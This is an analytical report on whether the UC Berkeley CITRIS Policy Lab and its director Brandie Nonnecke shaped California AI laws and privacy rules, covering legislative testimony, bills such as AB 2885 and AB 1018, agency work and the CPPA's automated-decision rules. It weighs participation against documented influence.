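# The CITRIS Policy Lab's influence on California AI policy

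## What the CITRIS Policy Lab was and how its influence can be judged

The CITRIS Policy Lab was a technology policy group founded in 2018 at the University of California (UC), Berkeley. It worked on subjects such as artificial intelligence (AI), online disinformation and data privacy, and tried to bring university research to California's lawmakers and agency leaders. Brandie Nonnecke, a communications policy researcher, co-founded the Lab and directed it until 2025. Its parent institute, CITRIS, continues the work as CITRIS Tech Policy.

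The CITRIS Policy Lab took part in a legislative hearing in February 2024, Nonnecke joined the board of the state's privacy agency, and Lab affiliates reviewed a draft state report on AI. It is much less clear that their involvement changed any law or rule. The answer depends on which work counts as the Lab's own and what kind of evidence would settle the question.

### A policy group inside a technology institute

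The Center for Information Technology Research in the Interest of Society (CITRIS) is one of four research institutes that Governor Gray Davis's office launched at the University of California in 2000. The Legislature created it in 2001, according to CITRIS, to "shorten the pipeline" between laboratory research and new products, companies and industries. It draws on faculty from the Berkeley, Davis, Merced and Santa Cruz campuses. In 2016 it became CITRIS and the Banatao Institute, named after Dado and Maria Banatao, two early backers. It mostly supports applied technology, through seed grants, test beds, a nanofabrication laboratory and a startup accelerator.

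The state government had set up the Lab's parent organization, and the Lab's founders had already worked with a future governor. In 2014 Nonnecke, Camille Crittenden (then deputy director of CITRIS) and the Berkeley engineer Ken Goldberg built the California Report Card with the office of Gavin Newsom, then lieutenant governor. Residents used it to grade the state on matters such as health care and the cost of education, according to a profile of Nonnecke by Vo. This access to Newsom's office predates the Lab, so it can't be credited to the Lab.

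CITRIS advertised for a director on 8 October 2018 and gave Nonnecke the job late that year, at the end of her postdoctoral appointment. According to Vo, the new group was meant to give researchers a way to engage with policymakers. It would recruit experts from the four campuses to help draft bills and brief the Legislature and Congress.

CITRIS's advertisement for the director's post, *Job Opportunity*, assigned 30% of the director's time to running the Lab and a sister programme, Tech for Social Good. It assigned another 20% to research support, conferences and public relations, and 10% each to fundraising and assessing the programme's effectiveness. None of the listed duties mentions a bill, a hearing or a legislator, so the director had to fit any work in Sacramento around running an academic programme.

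The director and the deputy director of CITRIS set the research agenda. They consulted a faculty board from the four campuses and an external board with members from academia, business, government and non-profit groups, according to the Lab's website. An old CITRIS staff page lists eleven faculty advisers and a dozen affiliated scholars, including Hany Farid, a Berkeley computer scientist who works on deepfakes, and David Evan Harris, a Berkeley public scholar. Nearly all of them also had a post elsewhere. Farid or Harris may therefore speak to a legislator as a Berkeley academic or a well-known expert rather than for the Lab, and a law that draws on Farid's research does not necessarily draw on the Lab's. It seems fair to credit the Lab where it published or organised the work, or where the person appeared under its name.

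The public record of the CITRIS Policy Lab's funding is too piecemeal to establish its budget. The Lab spoke of "a wide range of sponsors and partners", and a few of them can be matched to projects. Microsoft supported a report on the future of public sector work, one of the early projects CITRIS announced. Microsoft also sells software to governments, but its support does not show that it shaped the findings. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, recommended a $600,000 grant for a fellowship programme that the Lab ran with another Berkeley centre, according to the institute's *University of California at Berkeley* (2023).

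The Lab's output was also varied. It built a database of federal and California legislation on AI, held a competition for student projects about deepfakes, and published reports, articles and policy briefs, including one by Nonnecke for the incoming Biden administration. In 2023 it launched TecHype, a video and podcast series that corrects common misunderstandings about new technology. Much of this work was for students and the general public and did not address a particular bill. Legislative aides may well have used the database, but people rarely cite the tools they use to look up bills.

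### The Goldman School and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity

The Goldman School of Public Policy is one of two other parts of Berkeley that come up often in the Lab's history. Nonnecke was an associate research professor there and directed the Tech Policy Initiative, which the CITRIS Policy Lab's *Tech Policy Fellowship Application* describes as a joint venture of the school and the Lab. Together they offered unpaid fellowships for 2024–25 to people from industry, journalism, government and academia, who were to produce a research article or white paper.

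The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) was the Lab's main partner on AI. It has been housed in Berkeley's School of Information since 2015 and started the AI Security Initiative, a programme on managing AI risk, in 2019, according to a Berkeley job advertisement on Mediabistro. In 2022 the Lab and the Initiative launched the AI Policy Hub, which CITRIS presented as a way to train researchers to develop rules and policy frameworks for AI. According to CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub hosts inaugural research symposium*, Nonnecke and Jessica Newman directed the Hub jointly. Newman also led the AI Security Initiative and was one of the Lab's affiliated scholars. The Hub took in eighteen graduate fellows over three cohorts.

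The Lab and CLTC overlap so much that their contributions to the Hub are nearly impossible to separate. If a fellow's work influenced a policy, both centres can claim credit for it, and so can the fellow's department.

### Which dates matter

Nonnecke left Berkeley in the first half of 2025. Publishers Weekly reported that June that she had "recently transitioned" to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology policy non-profit. The Lab's name changed between late March and early August of that year. CITRIS still used "Policy Lab" in a headline on 26 March, but by 8 August its notice about a graduate course, *Apply now*, named the "CITRIS Tech Policy initiative" as the host. Two weeks later, CITRIS described the initiative as "formerly known as the CITRIS Policy Lab". Nonnecke's departure may have prompted the change, but this is a guess.

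Crittenden, the other co-founder, now leads the work. CITRIS lists her as director of CITRIS Tech Policy and executive director of the institute. CITRIS called for nominations for a faculty director in October 2026, so this looks like an interim arrangement, or at least one that it wants to change.

The date of a piece of work is a better guide to its origin than its label, because CITRIS has relabelled its archive. Its news site now files even the 2018 advertisement for a "CITRIS Policy Lab Director" under CITRIS Tech Policy. In a March 2026 article, *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*, CITRIS wrote that CLTC founded the Hub in 2022 with "CITRIS Tech Policy", a name that did not yet exist. Work from before the name change belongs to the Lab, later work belongs to CITRIS Tech Policy, and what Nonnecke has done since she left belongs to neither. She was appointed to the privacy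 board while she ran the Lab, but any vote she cast after moving is not the Lab's.

The California Policy Lab, founded in 2017, is a different organisation. It does research with government agencies, has an office in Sacramento and receives University of California money. If "the Policy Lab" is thanked in a state document, the name may well refer to the California Policy Lab.

### How an outside expert reaches a California policy

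A legislator introduces a California bill as its author, and the bill goes through committees and floor votes in both houses before it reaches the governor. State agencies then write the detailed rules that many laws require. Experts can contribute at almost any stage, and the stage affects how much evidence of their involvement remains.

The most visible way to reach legislators is an informational hearing, where a committee invites speakers to explain a subject, usually before members have settled on particular bills or when no vote is planned. The agenda and video show who spoke and what they recommended, but not whom they persuaded.

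Committee analyses are less conspicuous and often more useful as evidence. Before a committee hears a bill, its staff write a report on what the bill does, the problem behind it, and who supports or opposes it. If the staff relied on a study, they may cite it, which leaves a dated official document naming the source. Members and their aides read these reports when they decide how to vote, so a citation there has at least reached them.

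Agencies can also pay a university for research, training or people. *Shaping California's Digital Future* (CITRIS, 2026) describes a fellowship, run by CITRIS and originally funded from the Governor's budget, that places students in the California Department of Technology and partner agencies. Such an agreement shows what the agency asked for, but not how it used the result. The use of fellows' work is even harder to trace because it becomes part of their team's work.

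An appointment brings an expert closest to the decision. Crittenden chaired the state's Blockchain Working Group in 2019–20, according to CITRIS's *Camille Crittenden*, and Nonnecke became one of five members of the privacy agency's board. A board member votes as an individual with a public duty, and it would be odd to treat her vote as her employer's.

Finally, officials and people writing state reports ask outsiders to review drafts. Affiliates of the Lab reviewed the state's draft report on AI in March 2025. A reviewer can change a text considerably or make only minor corrections. Unless the comments are public, the only way to judge a reviewer's influence is to compare the draft with the final version, and even then several reviewers may have made the same point.

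CITRIS Tech Policy has since added teaching as a way to influence policy. CITRIS's *Job opportunity* offered a law or doctoral student $30 an hour to prepare a course in which graduate students would draft policy concepts "for potential use by California state legislators". As research lead, the student would also interview legislators and their staff before the course began. The graduate students met policymakers in Sacramento for a day of conversations on 3 February 2026.

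All of these people work under a constraint that advocacy groups do not share. UC ANR, the university's agriculture and natural resources division, tells its staff, "You can't lobby, but you can advocate." An earlier fact sheet, UC ANR (2019), tells them not to speak, or appear to speak, for the University without authorisation. That guidance is for one division, but the concern about using the University's name presumably applies to a policy group at Berkeley as well. The constraint also affects the evidence, because a university researcher who explains a problem to an aide over the phone may not appear in any record, whereas an advocacy group that proposes a bill is recorded as its sponsor, meaning the outside organisation behind it, and groups that write in support are named in the committee analysis.

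### Four grades of evidence

It helps to distinguish four grades of claims about influence, from weakest to strongest: participation ("she was there"), resemblance, documented use, and counterfactual effect ("it would not have happened without her").

Suppose a researcher studies software that landlords use to score rental applicants. In March she testifies to a committee and recommends that landlords tell every rejected applicant the main reasons for the score within fourteen days. In September the governor signs a bill with the same duty and deadline. Her testimony shows participation, and the match between the law and her advice shows resemblance, but nothing yet shows that her advice led to the law. A tenants' union might have asked for the same thing, or the legislator who wrote the bill might have borrowed the deadline from an older law on credit.

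Now suppose staff cited her testimony in the committee analysis as the reason for the fourteen-day limit. That is documented use. Counterfactual effect means that the law would have been different without her. The case for that would be strong if the first version of the bill had no deadline, no other group had asked for one, and the author's aide remembered adding it after the hearing. It still wouldn't quite be proof, since someone else might have spotted the gap a month later.

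The grades measure the quality of the evidence, not the amount of influence. A single well-timed phone call can change a bill and leave evidence only of participation, or none at all. Conversely, staff can cite a study in support of a decision the bill's author had already made.

It is usually hard to prove that academic advice influenced a policy rather than just resembling it, partly because many groups tend to give the same advice on AI. Dozens recommend that developers disclose more, test for bias and report accidents, so a bill that requires these things resembles the advice of all of them. A match on an unusual detail, such as an odd threshold or definition, is better evidence of influence than a match on general principles.

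Committees also choose their witnesses. A legislator who already wants to regulate landlords' software will probably invite a researcher who thinks it needs regulating. The bill and the testimony then agree because the legislator's existing view led to both, but the timing looks the same as if the testimony had produced the bill. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the testimony, so telling the two cases apart requires evidence of what the bill's author intended before the hearing, usually an early draft or a candid interview.

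CITRIS's own news pages are good evidence for the lower end of this scale. If CITRIS reports that a hearing, appointment or showcase took place on a given day, we have little reason to doubt it, and an outsider could check. Its claims about effects are much vaguer. The article on the Hub credits the eighteen fellows with having "helped to embed technical defense into national policy" but does not name the policy. The *Shaping Technology Policy* section of CITRIS's 2024 annual report says that Nonnecke explains new technology "to help lawmakers create responsible policy", without naming a law. Vo's profile says the Lab's experts help draft bills but does not identify one.

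The claims may still be true, but an institute writes such pages for prospective students, donors and partners, and has good reason to describe its work generously. Crittenden, for example, ended her remarks on the state fellowship by hoping for "additional support". Showing that the lab affected policy also requires evidence from the government: a change between two versions of a bill, a citation by committee staff, or an official's own account of why a rule took the form it did.

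## Testimony to the Legislature and the bills that followed

Testimony was the Lab's most visible service to California's legislators. The Lab also co-hosted a briefing at the State Capitol one spring to "support accountability in government use of AI", according to its *AI that's fair, reliable, safe*. The notice gives no year, but the briefing must have taken place in 2019 or later because the Lab had no director until the end of 2018.

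The CITRIS Policy Lab's database of federal and California AI bills had 77 records when the Lab announced it. Each record summarized a bill and listed its topic, its status, and the party and district of the legislator who introduced it. The Lab promised monthly updates. Nonnecke described the database to the Assembly's privacy committee in February 2024.

Seven weeks later the committee's staff counted 63 bills and resolutions from the 2023–24 session that contained the phrase "artificial intelligence", up from 13 in the previous session. The count appears in their analysis of a bill to define AI, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2885* (2024). The staff gave no source for the figures and cited neither the Lab's database nor the briefing. Either the database or the Legislature's own bill search would have been a convenient place to start.

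### The hearing of 27 February 2024

The privacy committee called the hearing to learn about AI before it took up the year's bills. Its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from Orinda, told members they would not discuss particular bills that day. Their colleagues had already introduced more than 30 AI bills in the Assembly alone, and she wanted to turn them into "a single regulatory framework", according to the transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024).

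*Understanding AI* (2024), the agenda of the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, lists Nonnecke as the only witness on the first panel. The witnesses on the second panel, which covered how to define AI in state law, were Ashkan Soltani, then executive director of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), and Gerard de Graaf, the European Union's digital envoy in San Francisco. The third panel consisted of three professors, including Hany Farid.

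Much of Nonnecke's testimony explained the basics of machine learning. In one example, software that had learned to recognise apples as round, red things with stems would reject a green apple and accept a red tomato. To show how a system can pursue the wrong goal, she described a boat-racing game in which the software circled endlessly, collecting points without finishing the race. She also told members not to believe anyone who said that nobody could look inside a "black box" system, since an examiner can, for instance, change one input and see whether the decision changes. *Understanding AI*, the committee's background paper, had already explained machine learning and neural networks, so members who had read it could have learned most of the basics without her testimony.

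Nonnecke gave most of her advice in answer to questions. Buffy Wicks, a Democrat from Oakland, asked what kind of framework the state should adopt. Nonnecke recommended the approach of the EU's AI Act, which sets duties according to how risky a use is, not the type of AI. When Wicks asked whether the industry was regulating itself effectively, Nonnecke said no, because companies have reason to assess risks in whatever way lets them stay in business. She also warned against letting industry decide what a risk assessment looks like. Asked about bias, she said no system can be free of every kind, so its auditors have to decide which bias matters most in that use. For a hiring tool, it might be rejecting women more often than men.

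She called Governor Newsom's executive order on generative AI (the kind that produces text, images and other content) "a little bit short sighted" and compared it to chasing a "shiny toy". The order directed state agencies to look for ways to use generative AI. She said other kinds of AI could also make agencies more efficient, and that many were already in use across the state. In saying this, she drew on the Lab's two-year project with the Department of Technology and on the University of California's principles for AI.

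Bauer-Kahan then raised the hard limits on more advanced AI that some advocates wanted, and said they did not seem feasible to her. Nonnecke agreed, calling them "completely infeasible". A resolution urging a six-month federal moratorium on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 died in the same committee that session, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *2023-24 Legislative Bill Summary*. Nonnecke should not be credited with that outcome, since Bauer-Kahan, the committee's chair, had given her own view before she heard Nonnecke's.

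The testimony helped frame the discussion for the rest of the afternoon. Soltani referred to it when discussing risk assessments, de Graaf when discussing auditors, and Orly Lobel, a law professor on the third panel, when discussing black boxes. Bauer-Kahan, the chair, called Nonnecke "our partner at the UC" and mentioned that they had "spent time together". So Nonnecke may well have also advised her in private, which no transcript would show.

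### The definition of AI

Nonnecke showed the committee how definitions of AI had changed. The federal National AI Initiative Act of 2020 covers systems that pursue "human-defined objectives". The National Institute of Standards and Technology left "human-defined" out of the definition in its framework for managing AI risk. Nonnecke thought this mattered because the field was moving towards objectives that machines define. A law with the older wording might not cover systems with such objectives.

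In their April analysis of Assembly Bill (AB) 2885, the staff listed twelve bills that defined AI. Eight used the older wording, which referred to human-defined objectives. One of the eight was AB 2930, which Bauer-Kahan had introduced on 15 February, twelve days before the hearing (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2930*, 2024).

She used the newer wording in AB 2885, which defines AI as an "engineered or machine-based system" that can infer from its input how to generate outputs, "for explicit or implicit objectives". Newsom signed the bill in 2024, and legislators have used the definition since. The August 2026 text of AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, repeats it word for word.

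The dates suggest that Bauer-Kahan came to favour the newer wording between mid-February and April, a period that included the hearing, although AB 2930 may just have reused older text. They don't suggest that Nonnecke in particular persuaded her. On the next panel, de Graaf made the same argument in more detail. He said that a self-driving car may learn to save fuel even if nobody programmed it to, and called this an implicit objective. He criticised the "human-defined" wording in California's bills and urged the committee to use the latest definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Soltani said that the CPPA's draft definition also closely followed the OECD's. After listening to both men, Bauer-Kahan said there "seems to be consensus around moving towards the OECD definition".

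The committee's staff credited the OECD for the definition and NIST for the words "engineered or", and defended those words by citing research on computing with biological tissue. Bauer-Kahan had said at the hearing that she was learning about that subject from the committee's science fellow. Nonnecke had read NIST's wording aloud earlier that afternoon, so she may have been the first to present it to some members. But the only evidence that she influenced the definition is its resemblance to what she read, and the state would probably have ended up with much the same definition without her.

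### Oversight of auditors

Nonnecke also said that as governments start to require risk assessments, AI developers will turn to outside auditors, and some may pay for a certificate without a proper check. She suggested that the auditors might need licences of their own. De Graaf called this "a very valid point" and said that the EU regulates the bodies that certify products.

In 2025 Bauer-Kahan carried AB 1405, which would have created a public register of AI auditors. Before carrying out an audit required by state law, auditors would have had to enrol with the Government Operations Agency and describe their procedures, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). They could not have had a financial stake in the company they audited, or worked for it in the twelve months before or after the audit. The agency would also have collected reports of misconduct. This looks lighter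 than a licence, since the requirements Senate staff listed include no examination. The bill would also have required auditors to follow "generally accepted industry best practices", which is slightly at odds with Nonnecke's warning about industry setting the terms.

The Senate's staff said that AB 1405 implemented several recommendations from a report that the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another federal agency, published on 27 March 2024, a month after the hearing. The report had recommended work on certifying auditors. The staff did not mention Nonnecke, the Lab or the hearing. An analysis by Bauer-Kahan's own committee would be more likely to mention the hearing, because its members had heard the testimony.

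Worries about unqualified auditors were already common by then. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed AB 1405 partly because the field had no robust framework for auditors' professional conduct. It raised roughly the same problem as Nonnecke but concluded that the state should not create any auditing rules for private companies' systems.

AB 1405 stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee (Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, *2025 Legislative Bill Summary*, 2025). Bauer-Kahan tried again in 2026 with state Senator Jerry McNerney. *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) described their two bills as setting standards for independent assessments of AI systems and models. The Legislature passed a pair of AI bills from the two, according to the California State Senate's *In The News*. *California Leads the Way With New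 Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reported that Newsom had signed bills on independent audits by mid-September. These are presumably the same bills.

California therefore seems to have adopted the gist of Nonnecke's advice two and a half years after she gave it. But the 2026 bills may also draw on SB 813, McNerney's 2025 proposal that the attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models. As with the definition, the evidence of Nonnecke's influence is the resemblance between the legislation and her advice, but it is weaker here because so many others were calling for standards by 2026.

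### Assessment before release

Nonnecke praised the EU for making companies deal with risks before a product goes on the market. In the United States, she said, a person can sue over a discriminatory hiring tool, "but the harm has already happened".

Bauer-Kahan had already proposed requiring advance impact assessments for automated decision tools in her 2023 bill, AB 331. R Street Institute's *Will California Outsmart AI?* criticized that requirement. AB 331 died in the Assembly, and AB 2930, introduced just before the hearing, died in the Senate in 2024.

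She tried again in 2025 with AB 1018, which covered software that helps make important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job or a home. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called it her "third attempt" to realise the vision of the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 1018* (2025) lists the union SEIU California and the advocacy group TechEquity Action as the bill's sponsors.

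The Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16 in June 2025. That September, Bauer-Kahan paused it until 2026, partly for talks with the governor's office, according to her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025). *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), from the business group OCBC, reported in August that the bill was moving again in a much narrower form.

The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026) show what legislators gave up:

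- The early versions required developers to evaluate how well their systems performed. They also provided for third-party audits and let people opt out of an automated decision.
- Legislators then removed the audits and the right to opt out.
- They replaced the performance evaluations with impact assessments, and by 28 August 2026 they had removed those as well.

The last version would mainly have required developers to give their customers instructions for using the system. People would still have received a notice after a bad outcome and could have appealed, and public lawyers could have sued. These protections would mostly have helped people after something had gone wrong, which is close to the American pattern Nonnecke had criticised.

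AB 1018 appears to have died. It was ready for a final Senate vote on 30 August 2026, and CalMatters lists no action after that date. The two-year session has since ended (Alajaji, *Reflecting on Digital Rights Wins and Losses in Sacramento*, 2026), and the governor's deadline for signing bills passed on 30 September (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026). The evidence on this point shows only participation, because the bill's author held the view before Nonnecke testified and no law resulted.

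### Computing power and generative AI

Nonnecke also advised the committee that AI laws should focus on where people use a system. The Biden White House had instead used the computing power behind a model as a proxy for its risk. She expected companies to respond to a limit on computing power by staying just under it, and she pointed out that newer models were achieving more with less.

Newsom made a similar argument in September 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safeguards. In his veto message, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted at length, he questioned a threshold based on cost and computation and warned that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also used one of Nonnecke's phrases, "a false sense of security", probably by coincidence, since she had been talking about careless auditors and he was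 talking about a law that covered only the largest models. Newsom called the choice of threshold "key to the debate", which suggests that he had heard the argument from many people.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which still uses computing power as a proxy, although Nonnecke had advised against it. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature on refining the law's scope as the technology changes. This may answer part of Nonnecke's objection.

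Legislators also largely ignored her advice not to single out generative AI. In 2024 they passed AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data, and SB 942, which requires them to mark what their systems produce and offer tools to detect it. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists other generative AI laws from the same session, including one on AI-written messages to patients. But AB 2930, which would have covered automated decisions more generally, failed.

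The Legislature had some reason to focus on generative AI, since fake images and synthetic text come from it and a labelling law is hard to write without mentioning it. Nonnecke's main worry was that legislators would look only at generative AI, but they did not quite do that. SB 1120, also from 2024, covers both AI and other software that health insurers use to review treatment.

### The results compared

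| Nonnecke's advice | Later measure | Status in late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that newer definitions drop "human-defined" | AB 2885 | Law since 2024 | Resemblance |
| Oversee third-party auditors | AB 1405, then two bills in 2026 | AB 1405 stalled in 2025; the 2026 bills are apparently law | Resemblance |
| Assess high-risk uses before release | AB 2930 and AB 1018 | AB 2930 died in 2024; AB 1018 apparently died in 2026 | Participation |
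| Don't use computing power as a proxy for risk | Veto of SB 1047, then SB 53 | SB 53 is law and uses a computing threshold | Resemblance for the veto; SB 53 goes against the advice |
| Don't single out generative AI | SB 942 and AB 2013 | Both are law | Participation; both laws go against the advice |

Farid's testimony may provide the most suggestive link between the hearing and a law. When a member asked whether the state could hold companies accountable for deepfakes, Nonnecke left the question to him. Farid said that the state could not stop teenagers from making fake sexual images, but that it could go after "choke points", such as the payment companies and web hosts that keep the services running. Bauer-Kahan called this "a really important" point.

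Her AB 621, which became law in 2025, strengthens legal remedies against "nudification" apps and websites and against online services that knowingly or recklessly facilitate them. The law resembles Farid's suggestion, which was fairly specific and which she praised on the spot, but the resemblance doesn't show that he influenced it. Although Farid was on the Lab's old staff page, he testified as a Berkeley professor of computer science, so the Lab can't take the credit.

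## Work with state agencies and the University of California

The Lab spent far longer working with the California Department of Technology than appearing before any committee. The Department sets technology policy for the rest of the state government, so advice it adopts can change software purchasing in many other departments without a vote in the Legislature.

### The Department of Technology study

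In July 2020 the CITRIS Policy Lab (2020) announced that it would spend a year studying AI tools in state departments with CLTC's AI Security Initiative. The departments included Motor Vehicles, Fish and Wildlife, and Water Resources. The researchers planned to recommend statewide policies for buying, developing, introducing and monitoring such tools, and to finish with a public symposium and a report. Nonnecke told legislators in February 2024 that the work had lasted two years and covered procurement.

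The state gave a similar account. At a Department forum for vendors, an official named Haase said the Lab was "studying the various AI use cases", according to Techwire's *Objectives of Statewide Artificial Intelligence Pilot*. The Lab's report was meant to inform the state's strategy and policy on adopting AI. The state was also considering a statewide pool of AI vendors, so it seems to have wanted the Lab's advice and had a purchasing decision to apply it to.

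It is unclear whether the Lab ever published the report. It may have given the Department a private copy, or briefed officials in person.

The state's later guidance on buying AI came instead from Newsom's executive order, under which the Government Operations Agency released procurement guidelines and a toolkit for generative AI in March 2024, according to the agency's *California releases GenAI guidelines* (2024). The California Department of Technology's *GenAI General Guidance* (2024), which covers training, risk assessment and procurement, lists state departments as its authors. The generative AI policy in the California State Administrative Manual, the rulebook for state departments, refers readers to other state manuals, the Civil Code and NIST's framework for managing AI risk. Neither the *General Guidance* nor the manual's policy is known to cite the Lab.

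AI use had also changed by then. The Lab began its study more than two years before ChatGPT came out, when departments were more likely to use AI to sort or predict things than to write text. Some of its advice would probably still have applied, such as testing a tool before buying it and monitoring it afterwards. But that advice was standard by 2024, so finding it in the state's guidance would be weak evidence of the Lab's influence. Nonnecke called the executive order short-sighted a month before the guidelines came out, which suggests that she didn't think the state had learned the project's broader lessons.

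The evidence of influence here is that the lab participated and an official said the state meant to use the result. The evidence could be stronger if the report made an unusual recommendation that later appeared in the state's guidance.

The Department still has reasons to consult academics. Section 11549.65 of the California Government Code directs it to do so "as appropriate" when it updates its AI report, so it can choose whom to ask and when. Newsom signed another executive order on AI, N-5-26, in March 2026. It gave the Department of Technology and the Department of General Services 120 days to produce their first results, and it lays the groundwork for vendor standards on bias and civil rights, according to a column in Industry Insider. Those standards would be a natural place to use the advice from the 2020 study, if the Department still has it.

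### The Responsible Technology Fellows

CITRIS now places students with the Department and other state agencies. In spring 2026, undergraduates and graduate students from the four CITRIS campuses spent five months in remote roles. According to CITRIS, they worked on data services, cybersecurity, responsible AI and digital identity systems, and took workshops in subjects such as project management.

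In its account of the final showcase that May, CITRIS didn't say how many fellows took part or describe any individual project, which makes the programme hard to assess. A student who drafts the state's test for biased software could affect policy for years, but one who tidies a database probably won't, even if the work is useful. Mentors from state departments praised the fellows' contribution, but they did so at an event held to celebrate the programme.

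When it announced the spring placements, CITRIS said one aim was to build "a pipeline of leaders" who can help the public sector adopt AI responsibly. If the pipeline works, some fellows should end up in state jobs. CITRIS's account of the showcase names no fellow who took one, but it came too early to show much about that year's group. The AI Policy Hub's alumni have had more time to find state jobs. CITRIS described the range of fields in the Hub's 2024 class, from electrical engineering to social welfare, but did not report where earlier fellows had gone to work. Some may well work for the state, and a list of alumni and their employers would show whether they do.

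The fellowship started with funds from the Governor's budget and needs more money to continue. Crittenden's public hope for more support suggests that CITRIS had not secured the next round by May 2026. Chris Given, the state's chief information officer and director of the Department of Technology, attended the showcase and, according to CITRIS, has joined the institute's advisory board. His involvement probably helps the fellowship's chances, but it also makes CITRIS's influence on the state harder to establish. If CITRIS and the Department later agree on something, Given may have persuaded CITRIS rather than the reverse.

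### Nonnecke's seat on the privacy board

California voters created the CPPA through a ballot measure in 2020. Its five board members vote on rules that businesses have to follow, a power that witnesses and advisers don't have. Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas appointed Nonnecke to the board in early 2025, while she was still director of the Lab, according to CITRIS's *Nonnecke named to state privacy protection agency board*. CITRIS did not report his reasons, though her work at the Lab was presumably a large part of her qualifications.

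She joined late in the agency's longest project, a set of rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. The agency first asked for public comments on these subjects in September 2021. Two earlier board members, Lydia de la Torre and Vincent Le, then worked with staff on a first draft, as the board's chair, Jennifer Urban, recalled in a September 2025 transcript (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025). Formal rulemaking began in November 2024, and the first comment period closed in February 2025.

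#### The board narrows the rules without her

Nonnecke was absent on 4 April 2025, when the board made its most important decision on the ADMT rules. The meeting transcript lists her as the only member absent at roll call (California Privacy Protection Agency, 2025).

The question was how much a person must take part in a decision before it no longer counts as automated. Staff offered the other four members three alternatives to the existing draft:

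- The first would have covered software that merely assists a person, much like the definition that applies to the state government's own systems.
- The second left out any decision in which a suitably informed person took part.
- The third covered only decisions that software made entirely alone.

Urban argued against the third option with an example from health insurance. She had read about a doctor who decided 60,000 claims in a month, because an automated process lined them up and the doctor just ticked a box. A person had technically made each decision, so a rule limited to "solely" automated decisions would not have covered any of them.

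The four members settled on the second option, which borrows from Colorado's privacy rules and European data protection law. Philip Laird, the agency's general counsel, confirmed that involving a qualified person "gets you out of this entire regulatory scheme". The members also wanted to remove behavioural advertising and every mention of artificial intelligence, a term that board member Jeffrey Worthe said appeared 17 times.

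The CPPA board had several reasons to cut back its draft rules, none of which came from Nonnecke or the Lab. Alastair Mactaggart, a board member who had helped create the privacy law, thought the draft strayed from privacy into regulating AI and predicted repeated lawsuits, according to IAPP's *CPPA trims requirements from proposed ADMT rules*. Businesses had also sent many objections. The board wanted to leave the Legislature room to write a broader AI law, according to LaCasse in *CPPA Board tees up new consultation on draft ADMT, cybersecurity audit*.

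#### What Nonnecke said

On 1 May the board voted 5–0 to release the revised draft for comment, according to Privacy Daily's *Calif Privacy Agency Provides More Time to Digest Revised ADMT Draft* (2025). Urban worried that staff had pared the draft "to the bone" to satisfy businesses.

Nonnecke was concerned that a company might pay for a risk assessment without knowing whether the outside assessor had done it properly. She said that "more clarity around what does a risk assessment actually look like would be helpful", and pointed to two bills that might provide it, SB 813 and AB 1405. She had raised a similar concern about careless auditors in her 2024 testimony, but this time she looked to the Legislature for a solution rather than trying to write one into the agency's rules.

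Her most detailed intervention came on 24 July, when the board took its final vote. She asked how the agency would make sure that companies repeated their assessments often enough when a system keeps learning after it has been assessed. In her example, customers type in personal details that the company never asked for, and the model might gradually start to use those details in its decisions without the company noticing.

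Neelofer Shaikh, one of the agency's lawyers, replied that businesses must review an assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. Nonnecke thought three years "seems like a pretty long time". She also said the 45-day rule was weak because companies that don't audit a model won't know that it has changed. Shaikh said that consumer complaints could count as a sign of a material change, and that the agency would consider further guidance. Urban shared Nonnecke's concern and wanted the agency to monitor the problem, according to the July transcript from the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025).

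The exchange did not change the rules. Staff had recommended adopting the text unchanged, and the board approved it unanimously, according to *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope* (Joglekar, Mushahwar and Wagner, 2025). If the agency later shortens the three-year interval or explains how to detect gradual changes in a model, Nonnecke could reasonably claim to have raised the issue.

Earlier that day, Nonnecke disagreed with other board members about AB 302, a bill to help elected officials get their details deleted by data brokers, which trade in personal information. Brokers would have had five days to comply instead of 45. Nonnecke said she opposed the bill because officials already had the right to ask for deletion and victims of domestic abuse might have an equally good claim to special treatment. Other members wanted to cooperate with the bill's author, who chaired the Assembly's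 privacy committee, and proposed supporting the bill if the author amended it. Nonnecke made that motion, and it passed 5–0.

#### What the final rules require

Software counts as ADMT if it handles personal information and its output wholly or substantially replaces a person's decision, according to Joglekar and colleagues. The ADMT requirements apply when a business uses it for a significant decision, such as whether someone gets a job, home, loan, place on a course or health care. Assigning work to employees also counts as a significant decision.

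If an employer's software rejects some job applicants without anyone reading their applications, the employer has to tell applicants about the software beforehand and give them access to information about how it was used. It also has to let them opt out, with some exceptions, such as when they can appeal to a person. The ADMT requirements don't apply if a recruiter who understands the software's output reviews each application and has the authority to overrule the software.

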